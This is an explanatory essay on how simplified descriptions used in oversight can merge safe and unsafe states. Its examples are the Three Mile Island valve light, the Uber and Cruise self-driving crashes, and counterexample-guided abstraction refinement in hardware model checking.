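# Choosing abstractions for oversight so that dangerous distinctions are not merged away

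## What an abstraction merges, and when that is dangerous

An abstraction is a simplified description used in place of the full condition of a system. A warning light, a class label such as "pedestrian" and a one-page summary of a long record are all abstractions. Each leaves detail out, so different situations can share one description. This is usually harmless and often intended. It becomes dangerous when a safe situation and an unsafe one share a description, because an overseer who relies on that description cannot tell them apart. Engineers who verify hardware, programmers of self-driving cars and people who train or monitor AI systems all face this problem. A small and well-documented example comes from a nuclear power station.

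### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped. Pressure in the cooling system rose and a relief valve opened, as designed. The valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, when the pressure had dropped far enough, but it stuck open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), instruments in the control room showed the valve as closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was pouring out as steam.

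The instrument at fault was a light on the control panel. It showed that the control system had sent the relief valve the signal to close, but it had no link to the valve's position. The light had been added as a fix after the valve stuck open about a year before.

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, though a backup valve on the same line could have stopped the leak at any time. Meanwhile the operators, who thought the system had too much water, cut the emergency pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 and began draining coolant. About 32,000 gallons, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped in the first 100 minutes. The top of the reactor core eventually lost its cover of water and suffered severe damage.

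### Cells, mixed cells and refinement

The relevant part of the plant's condition fits into a pair: what the control system commanded, and where the valve was. There are four such pairs: (close, closed), (close, stuck open), (open, open) and (open, stuck closed). Each is a *concrete state*, a full description of the situation before anyone leaves anything out. (A real reactor needs vastly more than two entries, but two are enough here.) An *abstraction* is a function, usually written φ, that maps each concrete state to a simpler description. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it in just this way, and adds that the central question of the theory is which information to throw away. The light keeps the command and throws away the position:

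φ(close, closed) = φ(close, stuck open) = "close"

φ(open, open) = φ(open, stuck closed) = "open"

A *cell* is the set of all concrete states that share a description, so the light has two cells with two states in each. A *safety property* is a rule that sorts concrete states into safe and unsafe. A *mixed cell* contains both safe and unsafe states.

Whether a cell is mixed depends on the property. Only (close, stuck open) violates the property "no coolant escapes after a command to close", so the "close" cell is mixed. The "open" cell is not mixed, although it also merges two different states. If the property is instead "the valve opens when commanded to", only (open, stuck closed) violates it, so the "open" cell is the mixed one. It therefore makes little sense to call an abstraction safe without naming the danger it is supposed to reveal.

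An overseer can decide a safety property from the abstraction alone exactly when no cell mixes safe and unsafe states. If every cell is pure, the overseer can label each cell once and always be right. If some cell contains a safe state *s* and an unsafe state *t*, then φ(*s*) = φ(*t*), so any rule that uses only φ gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. Better training, a faster computer or a cleverer rule cannot help, because the abstraction has already removed the difference. Only states that can actually occur count, so the light would be adequate if the valve never stuck. But relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, before the accident.

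*Refinement* means splitting a cell into smaller ones so that a lost distinction becomes visible. According to the NRC's *Task II.D*, the regulator's plan after the accident called on plants to show the positions of relief and safety valves in the control room. That puts (close, closed) and (close, stuck open) in separate cells. Even before the accident, the design of the first reactor at Beaver Valley included a switch on the stem of each relief valve. Sound can also show whether a valve is open. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* reports tests of six types of valve under simulated plant conditions, in which noise levels were 100 to 1,000 times higher with the valve open than with it shut. An acoustic sensor responds to flowing steam, which is more directly related to the danger than the position of a stem.

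The light installed a year before the accident was also a refinement, since it distinguished "close" commands from "open" ones. But it did not separate the safe states from the unsafe ones, which a refinement must do to be useful.

Refining an abstraction does not always require a new sensor. The operators watched the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the coolant, and took a high level to mean that the system had plenty of water. But the level can also be high because steam bubbles around the core are pushing water up into the tank. Reading level and pressure together would have distinguished the two cases, because the pressure in the leaking system was low. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, noticed the high level and low pressure when he arrived at 4:45 a.m. and later testified that he had never seen that combination before.

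### Why merging is unavoidable

Overseers can't track every state of a large system because there are too many. A system with 20 components that can each be in two conditions has 2^20 states, a little over a million. With 300 such components, it has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) also points out that exact abstractions merge only situations that are fully identical, and in many environments no two situations are. Any useful simplification of those environments has to merge situations that differ at least slightly.

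Much of the detail an abstraction drops is safe to drop. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a study of where to place inspections in multi-stage processes, gives sensor noise and formatting choices as examples of detail that does not affect the outcome.

A display that separates every state leaves its operators to do the abstraction themselves, and human attention runs out well before computer memory does. At Three Mile Island, four tired operators faced more than 100 alarms early in the accident, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. Craig Faust, one of the operators, said afterwards that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Much of the information that could have revealed the open valve was available at the plant, including a temperature reading from the drain pipe below the valve, an alarm for high water in the containment building's sump, and rising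 pressure and temperature in the containment building.

Extra distinctions also need upkeep. Beaver Valley's first reactor later had acoustic detectors on its relief valves as well as the stem switches. In 1995 its operators proposed dropping the requirement for the acoustic detectors, partly because a fault in a redundant sensor could force the plant to shut down. So overseers have to choose which cells to split. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a method from hardware verification, splits a cell only where a false alarm shows that the split is needed.

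### Three readings of a mixed cell

An overseer who cannot split a mixed cell still has to act on it. Suppose 1% of "close" signals leave the valve open. Over 1,000 signals, the valve closes 990 times and sticks open 10 times, and the light looks the same every time.

Under the *worst-case reading*, the overseer treats a cell as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. The alarm then sounds after all 1,000 signals, which catches the 10 leaks but also produces 990 *false alarms*, or warnings without danger. Under the *representative reading*, which the operators at Three Mile Island applied to their light, the overseer treats every state in the cell as the typical one. The typical state is "closed", so the alarm never sounds and all 10 leaks become *missed detections*.

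The *average reading* gives the cell the weighted mean of the values of its states. If a leak counts as 1 and a closed valve as 0, the mean is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, a risk of 1%. This figure is correct over the long run, but it is the same on each of the 1,000 occasions, so it cannot be used to identify the ten leaks. Once someone sets a threshold for action, the average reading gives the same result as one of the other two readings.

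| Reading | What the overseer concludes from "close" | False alarms per 1,000 | Missed detections per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | unsafe | 990 | 0 |
| Average, alarm threshold below 1% | 1% risk, act | 990 | 0 |
| Average, alarm threshold above 1% | 1% risk, ignore | 0 | 10 |
| Representative | closed | 0 | 10 |

If a check takes one unit of effort and an undetected leak does *L* units of damage, checking after all 1,000 signals takes 1,000 units, while never checking lets 10 leaks do 10*L* of damage. Checking is therefore better whenever *L* exceeds 100, and a damaged reactor core is easily more than 100 times as bad as having to look at a thermometer. But this calculation leaves out how constant alarms affect people. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Under the plant's procedures, the crew had to close the backup valve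 if the drain pipe rose above 130°F. The pipe had been well above that for weeks because a valve was leaking slightly, yet the backup valve was still open on the morning of the accident. When a worst-case rule is triggered all the time, people can slip into the representative reading, treating each signal as the typical case, without anyone deciding that they should.

The average reading is the standard one in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. Abel and colleagues build an abstract state's rewards and transitions as weighted combinations of those of its members. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that different choices of weights allow many different abstract models of the same system. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that the abstract model can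 imitate the real one faithfully only if the weights vary so that they always match the true frequencies of the merged states.

A fixed 1% fails that test as soon as other evidence comes in. Suppose a very hot drain pipe follows 90% of stuck valves and 5% of closed ones. Among 1,000 signals, 9 stuck valves and about 50 closed ones would then have a hot pipe, so the risk of a stuck valve given a hot pipe is roughly 15%. An overseer who still uses 1% when the pipe is hot underestimates the risk by a factor of about 15.

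### Losing the present, the future or the past

The effects of a merge are easiest to describe with a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the usual model of step-by-step decisions. *Hierarchical State Abstraction Based on Structural Information Principles* (2023) defines an MDP by its states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, rewards, and discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks its action in each state. The *discount factor*, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of its full weight, and a disaster a hundred steps away has almost none.

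An agent that sees only which cell it is in, and not which state, must act the same way in every state of that cell. The crew had to either close the backup valve in both (close, closed) and (close, stuck open) or leave it open in both.

The valve light lost a feature of the present state, the position. A merge can also leave the present intact and lose a difference in what happens next. Fourteen seconds into the accident an operator noted that the emergency feedwater pumps were running. He did not notice that a valve was closed on each of the two lines, so no water could get through. At that moment the steam generators still held water, just as they would have with the valves open. About a minute and a half later they had boiled dry. "Pumps running" merged two plants that were alike at that instant in the respect that mattered, heat removal, and had different futures. (The crew opened the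 valves after eight minutes, and the lapse had no significant effect on the outcome.)

The formal test for this loss is *lumpability*, which *The Critical Horizon* takes from Kemeny and Snell (1960). It requires that, for any two states *s* and *s′* in the same cell and for every cell *z*, the probability that the next state falls in *z* is the same from *s* as from *s′*. When this condition holds, the cells form a Markov process of their own. If it doesn't hold, it can always be met by splitting the existing cells into more cells.

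Lumpability does not guarantee safety, however. If a single cell contains every state of the reactor, the next cell is always certain, so the abstraction is lumpable, but the overseer learns nothing about the reactor's state. A lumpable abstraction can still have mixed cells, so lumpability and the absence of mixed cells need separate checks.

When lumpability fails, the system's next step depends on how it reached the current cell. In a small example from *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, state 2a leads to state 3 and state 2b leads to state 4. If an abstraction merges 2a and 2b into one cell, that cell no longer determines the next step, even if the underlying system is deterministic. If 2a and 2b have different predecessors, an overseer who remembers the previous step can still tell them apart, but one who keeps only the current cell cannot.

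The drain pipe posed a problem of this kind. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, recalled readings of about 230°F, and the recorded data reached 285°F. He attributed the readings to residual heat, since the valve had just opened and the pipe would take time to cool. That was a reasonable explanation for a single reading, because the pipe would be hot whether the valve had just closed or was still open. A series of readings distinguishes the two cases, because the pipe cools only if the valve has closed. An abstraction may therefore take a whole history of states as its input. A system that discards its history can merge states it had already distinguished, as the software of a self-driving car did before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

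## A self-driving car that reset its memory of a pedestrian

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. According to its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet ahead, and the software tracked her until the car hit her. The software reported no sensor or system failures, but until 1.5 seconds before impact,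 every path it predicted for her lay outside the car's path.

### From a label to a predicted path

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study from the same investigation, describes how the software predicted where objects would move. The car carried radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. When they detected an object, the software calculated its speed and heading and gave it one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" for unknown objects. It then used the label to assign a goal, meaning where an object of that kind would normally be going. From the goal and the object's earlier positions, called its *tracking history*, it generated several possible paths. If one of them crossed the car's path, the car adjusted its plan or took emergency action.

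The software assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane in the direction of traffic. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, which it treated as static and ignored as an obstacle unless the object was directly in the car's way. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could still predict that such a person would cross the road, but only from their observed speed, and only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

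The label is an abstraction, and "other" was a mixed cell because it could include both an empty box lying in the next lane and an unrecognized person walking out of that lane. The software applied the representative reading and treated everything in the cell as static. Under the worst-case reading, it would have treated every unidentified object near the car's lane as about to enter it, and the car would often have braked for litter.

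Tracking history should have made up for much of this. The woman was about 10 feet from the median when the radar detected her, and the middle of the car's lane was about 40 feet from the median, based on the lane widths in the NTSB's report. So she walked roughly 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, a little over 5 feet a second. A stationary object does not move sideways, and a vehicle that keeps to its lane hardly does. Her positions over a second or two would have distinguished her from both, however the software classified her.

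But whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history and predicted its path as if it had only just detected it. This did the most harm with objects that are hard to identify, such as a person pushing a bicycle at night, because their labels change most often and their movements are hardest to predict from a label alone.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB extracted each change of label and predicted path from the car's data:

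| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
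| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Until the last two rows, the software alternated between two wrong predictions, neither of which put her in the car's lane. Just after her label changed, it had no history to use, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. If the new label lasted for a moment, the software combined the little history it then had with the goal that came with the label. For a vehicle or a bicycle, that goal was to follow the lane, so the software predicted that she would travel up the road beside the car.

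The software used only very short position histories. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it had labeled the pedestrian a "vehicle" for 0.3 seconds, in which she would have walked about a foot and a half. At 2.5 seconds, it had labeled her a "bicycle" for 0.1 seconds, in which she would have walked about six inches. By then she had walked about 15 feet since the first detection, but the software no longer used those earlier positions. The small sideways movements that remained could easily fit a vehicle or bicycle shifting within its lane.

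The software never labelled her a pedestrian. That label would not have helped immediately, because she was nowhere near a crosswalk and the software would have assigned her no goal. It would have needed to keep the label long enough to measure her speed.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. The software labelled her "other", again predicted that she would stay still, and planned to steer around her on the right. But the car was heading north and she was walking east, so she was moving towards the space the car was going to use. Within 0.3 seconds the plan had become impossible. The label changed back to "bicycle", and for the first time the software registered an emergency. By then the car had slowed from 45 mph to 43, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

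### The one-second delay in braking

With 1.2 seconds left, the car still did not brake, because Uber had programmed what it called *action suppression*, which held back any planned braking for one second after the software detected an emergency. During that second, the software checked the hazard and searched for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the suppression began. An emergency meant that avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity, or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second.

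Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the delay because it feared the car would respond to false alarms with extreme manoeuvres. A car that brakes hard for no reason can cause an accident. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car, though not necessarily because of needless braking. The test car had not hit a person in any of the 37, so needless braking could easily look like the more pressing problem on Uber's own record.

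Waiting to see whether an alarm persists filters out false alarms and does little harm when there is time to spare. Here, the labels and the missing history delayed the alarm until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a one-second wait used up five sixths of the remaining time. If the software had recognized the danger four seconds before impact, the same wait would have used up a quarter.

The rule for what the car did after the delay made this worse. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car would brake up to those limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to lessen the impact. Braking could also build up by only 5 m/s² per second, so reaching 7 m/s² would take 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left when the alarm came. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit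 her.

The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression can be reasonable in a system still under development, where errors are expected. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. The investigators judged that the lack of hard braking in those situations made testing on public roads more dangerous.

Uber had also disabled a backup, the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's installation switched both off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because even a modest loss of speed gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less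 than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so 17 is probably too high. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, also re-created the crash on a closed course with a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

### Probable cause

The labels don't appear in the NTSB's statement of probable cause, which attributes the crash to the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the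 car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds after.

The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car slowly towards the site while an officer in dark clothes stood in the road with a bicycle. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away, which a car covers in nearly ten seconds at 45 mph. A driver told to look for a pedestrian will spot one sooner than a driver who wasn't, but the investigators also found that the operator had a clear line of sight for the whole 5.6 seconds before impact.

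The NTSB listed several contributing factors. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators ineffectively and did too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The investigators traced all of this to a poor safety culture. They also cited weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

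Uber's part in the crash is hard to attribute to bad luck. The company had no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety. In the autumn of 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. The checks it did make caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

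Uber also knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators had encountered jaywalkers, and its training course included motorized dummies that stepped into the road. So the company taught its operators to watch for jaywalkers, a category its software could not represent, and then relied on a single operator to recognize them. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the software's known limits, including its failure to classify the woman correctly and predict her path. The crash can't be blamed on the labels alone, but they left the operator as almost the only remaining protection.

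### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them to predict its path. It could also assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. Of these two refinements, the new goal is useful only if the software has recognized a pedestrian, while the retained history can help even when the label is wrong, as it always was in Tempe.

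Uber gradually shortened the one-second suppression and then removed it. The car could now brake in an emergency even if this would only soften the impact, and its deceleration could reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, and Volvo's own safety systems then stayed on. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

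To test the repair, Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. It reported that the new version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at a distance of 88 metres, predicted that she would cross in front of the car, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a single crash that its engineers already knew in detail. The new software also included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the retained history contributed. Since the new version recognized her as a pedestrian early, the simulation is also weak evidence of how well it would handle an object whose label keeps changing.

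Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed the suppression. But it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. At lower speeds, fewer situations require hard braking, and a needless stop is less dangerous. Uber had not yet tested whether the software could do without the delay at 45 mph.

### The Cruise accident of October 2023

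On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying still based on features of the collision, such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It misclassified this frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over.

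The software's mistake concerned the woman's position, not the type of object. Cruise (2024) released an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the collision software treated unidentified objects as vulnerable road users. This assumes the worst case, the opposite of what Uber did with "other". But the software located the impact using tracking data recorded just before it, when only the woman's raised leg was in view of the relevant lidars, and the resulting track put her beside the car. A map error also contributed, because the taxi was already in the outermost lane but the map mislabelled the lane's edge.

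Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, likens the car's behaviour to forgetting. The car had tracked the woman for over 35 seconds before the other driver hit her, yet it moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could assess the scene. Unlike Uber's software, it had no known rule for discarding history. It lost track of her as she fell, and it chose its response without accounting for a pedestrian having just disappeared nearby.

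Cruise recalled the software on 950 driverless systems and said the updated version would have kept the taxi still. It estimated that a collision involving this fault and a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in all, so road testing alone was unlikely to expose the fault or confirm that the update had fixed it.

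## Model checking: splitting cells when a false alarm shows the need

Cruise's fault was so rare that road tests could easily have missed it. Model checking looks for rare faults without waiting for them to happen. A *model checker* is a program that takes a precise model of a system (its states, starting states and transitions) and checks whether the model has a desired property by exploring every state it can reach. If the property fails, the checker produces a *counterexample*, usually a path from a starting state to the failure. Unlike a test, which follows one path at a time, a model checker covers all of them, including those no tester thought to try.

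The main obstacle to model checking is *state explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of states as a system gains components. A chip with 500 one-bit latches has 2^500 states. Model checkers use compact formulas and diagrams to handle huge sets of states at once, but they still run out of memory on large industrial designs. Engineers therefore check an abstraction of the design, and they need to know what they can conclude about the chip from a result about the abstraction.

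### Existential abstraction

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) starts from *existential abstraction*, which turns each cell into a single state of the abstract model. The abstract model has a transition from cell *A* to cell *B* if at least one concrete state in *A* has a transition to at least one concrete state in *B*. Likewise, a cell is a starting cell if it contains at least one starting state. The transition rule applies the worst-case reading to movement, because it treats the whole cell as able to make any move that one of its members can make.

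Every real path therefore has a matching path of cells. But some paths of cells match no real path, because they enter a cell at one concrete state and leave it from another.

Clarke and colleagues prove that if a claim about all paths holds in the abstract model, it also holds in the real system. Any real path that broke the claim would have a matching path of cells in the abstract model, and that path would break it too. The result does not extend to claims that some path exists. For example, "The operators can always reach a safe shutdown" might hold in the abstract model only because the merging created a shutdown path that the real plant lacks.

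The theorem applies only when every *atomic formula* in the property *respects* the abstraction. Atomic formulas are the basic statements that a property is built from, such as "the light is red" or "the valve is closed". A statement respects the abstraction if, within each cell, it is either true in every state or false in every state.

The valve light at Three Mile Island can illustrate what happens otherwise. Clarke and colleagues label each cell with every atomic formula that is true in at least one of its states. The "close" cell contains a closed valve and a stuck-open one, so it gets both labels. If an engineer asks whether the valve is always closed after a "close" command, the answer is yes, because the cell is labelled "closed". If the engineer asks whether the valve is never stuck open after that command, the answer is no, because the cell is also labelled "stuck open". In the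 real plant the two questions mean the same thing. Labelling each cell only with what is true of all its states would swap the two answers. Under either labelling, the model checker approves a plant that can leak if the engineer happens to choose the wrong wording.

Clarke and colleagues meet the condition by building the first abstraction from the atomic formulas. Their software collects the formulas in the property and in the program's conditions, and merges two combinations of values only if each formula has the same truth value for both. In their example, the variables *x* and *y* can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the formulas are *x* = *y*, *x* < *y* and *y* = 2. The nine possible pairs form five cells. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) share a cell because *x* = *y* is true for both and the other two formulas are false. The pair (2, 2) has its own cell because it is the only pair for which *x* =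 *y* and *y* = 2 are both true.

### A traffic light that never turns red

A smaller example from the same paper is a traffic light that cycles from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to check is that, from any point on any path, the light eventually turns red. The real light has this property.

Now merge green and yellow into a single cell called "go". The abstract model has three transitions:

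- red → go, because red leads to green
- go → go, because green leads to yellow
- go → red, because yellow leads to red

The second transition allows the path red, go, go, go and so on forever without returning to red, which the model checker reports as a violation. No real light can follow this path, because it would have to pass from green to yellow repeatedly without ever leaving yellow. The path is a *spurious counterexample*, meaning a path to failure that exists in the abstract model but not in the real system.

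The abstraction meets the theorem's condition here, since neither green nor yellow is red. But the merge hides that green stays within the cell while yellow leaves it, so "go" fails the test for lumpability. Splitting "go" into green and yellow removes the false alarm. In a model this small, the split restores the original, but in a large one, a few splits may be enough to settle the property while most of the merges remain.

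### The refinement loop

CEGAR automates this repair. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Build the existential abstraction for the current cells.
2. Run the model checker on it. If the property holds, stop, because it also holds in the real system.
3. Otherwise, replay the counterexample in the real system. Start with all the real starting states in the first cell, find every state they can reach in one step, and keep those that lie in the second cell. Continue cell by cell.
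4. If any states are left at the end, the counterexample is real. Report it and stop.
5. If no states are left at some step, go back to the last cell that still had some, and split it so that the false path disappears.
6. Return to step 1 with the new cells.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the split with twelve states in four cells: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}. The model checker reports a path through all four. The replay keeps all three states in each of the first two cells, but only state 9 in the third. State 9 has no transition into the fourth cell, so the replay breaks there. The abstract model allowed the last step because it merged state 9, which the system can reach, with state 7, from which the system could fail by moving into the fourth cell. No real path from the start reaches state 7.

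The split must put 9 and 7 in different cells. State 8 is neither reachable on this path nor connected to the fourth cell, so it can go in either cell. With the cells {9} and {7, 8}, no path leads from the second cell through the third group of states to the fourth, and the alarm disappears.

An endless path such as red, go, go, go needs slightly different treatment, because nobody can replay it to the end. But each cell has finitely many states, so a replay that keeps returning to a cell with two states must soon repeat one of them, which makes a real loop. At the traffic light, the replay reaches green on the first "go" and yellow on the second, and has no state left for a third. Clarke and colleagues show that the size of the smallest cell in the loop limits how many rounds the replay needs, so they avoid unrolling the loop an exponential number of times.

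The procedure always ends because each split adds a cell and the system has finitely many states. In the worst case, splitting continues until every state has its own cell, and the abstraction is as large as the full model.

CEGAR relies on existential abstraction erring only towards false alarms. Engineers can check an alarm and, if it is false, use it to find the cell that needs splitting, but a missed danger gives them nothing to check. The representative reading of the valve light produced no false alarms, so splitting cells after false alarms would never have improved the light. Applying the method to another kind of oversight first requires an abstraction that errs towards false alarms rather than missed dangers.

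A coarser split leaves a smaller model to check next time, but Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest sufficient split is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The twelve-state example has only one variable, but in a chip the abstraction groups the values of several sets of variables separately. Each cell is a combination of these groups, so splitting one group cuts through many cells at once. The difficulty comes from states such as 8, which could go on either side of the split. When there are none, a fast algorithm finds the coarsest split. The software therefore puts all such states on the same side and accepts a split that may be finer than necessary.

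### The Fujitsu chip

The largest test in the 2000 paper was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. The company's engineers had already reduced about 61,500 lines of hardware description to about 10,600 by hand, which left roughly 500 latches, or 350 variables. Two leading model checkers of the time could not verify the reduced design, even after Clarke and colleagues improved one of them to ignore variables that had no influence on the property. Their own program abstracted 144 variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a subtle, previously unknown error.

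They also compared the program with the improved model checker on five public designs. On the largest, a PCI bus, the program took less than a quarter of the time. It used about 30% more memory to build the transitions but over 60% less during the check. On the two designs that were quickest to check, the running times were nearly the same.

The Fujitsu result shows that a few well-chosen splits can be enough to check a design that would otherwise be too large. But the theorem covers only the step from the reduced design to the abstraction, not the engineers' reduction by hand. If they had left out a part of the chip that contained an error, no amount of refinement would have revealed it.

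### Finding good splits and undoing needless ones

Later tools often derive their splits from *Craig interpolants*. Rümmer (2025), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, introduces them with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. The program keeps two numbers, *a* and *b*, which start at 0 and 1. Each round replaces *a* with *b*, and *b* with the sum of the old values. The property to check is that the result, *a*, is never negative.

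Suppose an abstraction records only whether *a* is negative. It then merges the state *a* = 0, *b* = 1, which occurs, with the state *a* = 0, *b* = −1, which does not. From the second state, the next round would make *a* equal to −1, so the model checker raises a false alarm.

An interpolant is a formula for a chosen point on a path. It follows from the steps before that point, guarantees that the rest of the path is safe, and uses only variables that both parts of the path share. For a run of two rounds, one interpolant at the midpoint is *b* ≥ 1. If the abstraction also records whether *b* ≥ 1, it separates the two merged states. In this program, that extra distinction is enough to prove the program safe, because if *a* is not negative and *b* is at least 1, both are still true after the next round. This is partly luck, since an interpolant is based on one particular path. It may fail on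 longer paths, and then the tool has to look for another.

Probabilities complicate the loop. If a system's probability of failure must be at most 1%, ten separate paths that each lead to failure with a probability of 0.2% break this limit together, but none does alone. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, show that for some systems and properties no set of paths, tree of paths or model without choices can serve as a counterexample. They instead use a small MDP, a part of the abstract model that breaks the property by itself. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, but a fast algorithm can find one from which nothing more can be removed. As in the loop without probabilities, the software then checks whether the real system can behave like the counterexample and refines the abstraction if it can't.

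Splits can also turn out to be unnecessary. *Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2009) describes a way to merge cells again without creating new false paths. In its example, the cells {2, 3} and {4, 5} can both be entered only from {1}, and both lead only to {6} and {7}. Merging them adds no false paths, because any false path through the merged cell existed before. Merging {1} with {2, 3} would add false paths, because the transition between them would become a loop on the new cell, which the model could repeat for ever. The test compares only transitions, so it could allow a safe cell to be merged with an unsafe one that has the same neighbours. A safety engineer would therefore also have to check that the merge respects the property.

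### Collisions in an aircraft safety system

The ACAS Xu system tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its designers modelled encounters as an MDP and computed the best advice for each situation in advance, which produced a table too large for the computers on board. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the space. Every second, one of the networks receives the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft and gives one of five commands: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

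These networks became a standard test for verification methods, but most studies checked only single decisions, such as whether the system commands a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network can pass such a check and still cause a collision, because the outcome also depends on how the aircraft moves and on later commands. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether collisions could occur.

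Bak and Tran *quantised* the states, rounding positions, headings and speeds to a grid. They ran the network at one point in each grid cell and applied its command to the whole cell, which is the representative reading. A proof by this method therefore covers a system that rounds its inputs before running the network, not the original system. An existential abstraction would have allowed every command the network could give anywhere in the cell. Bak and Tran calculated the movement of the aircraft between commands exactly, for whole sets of states.

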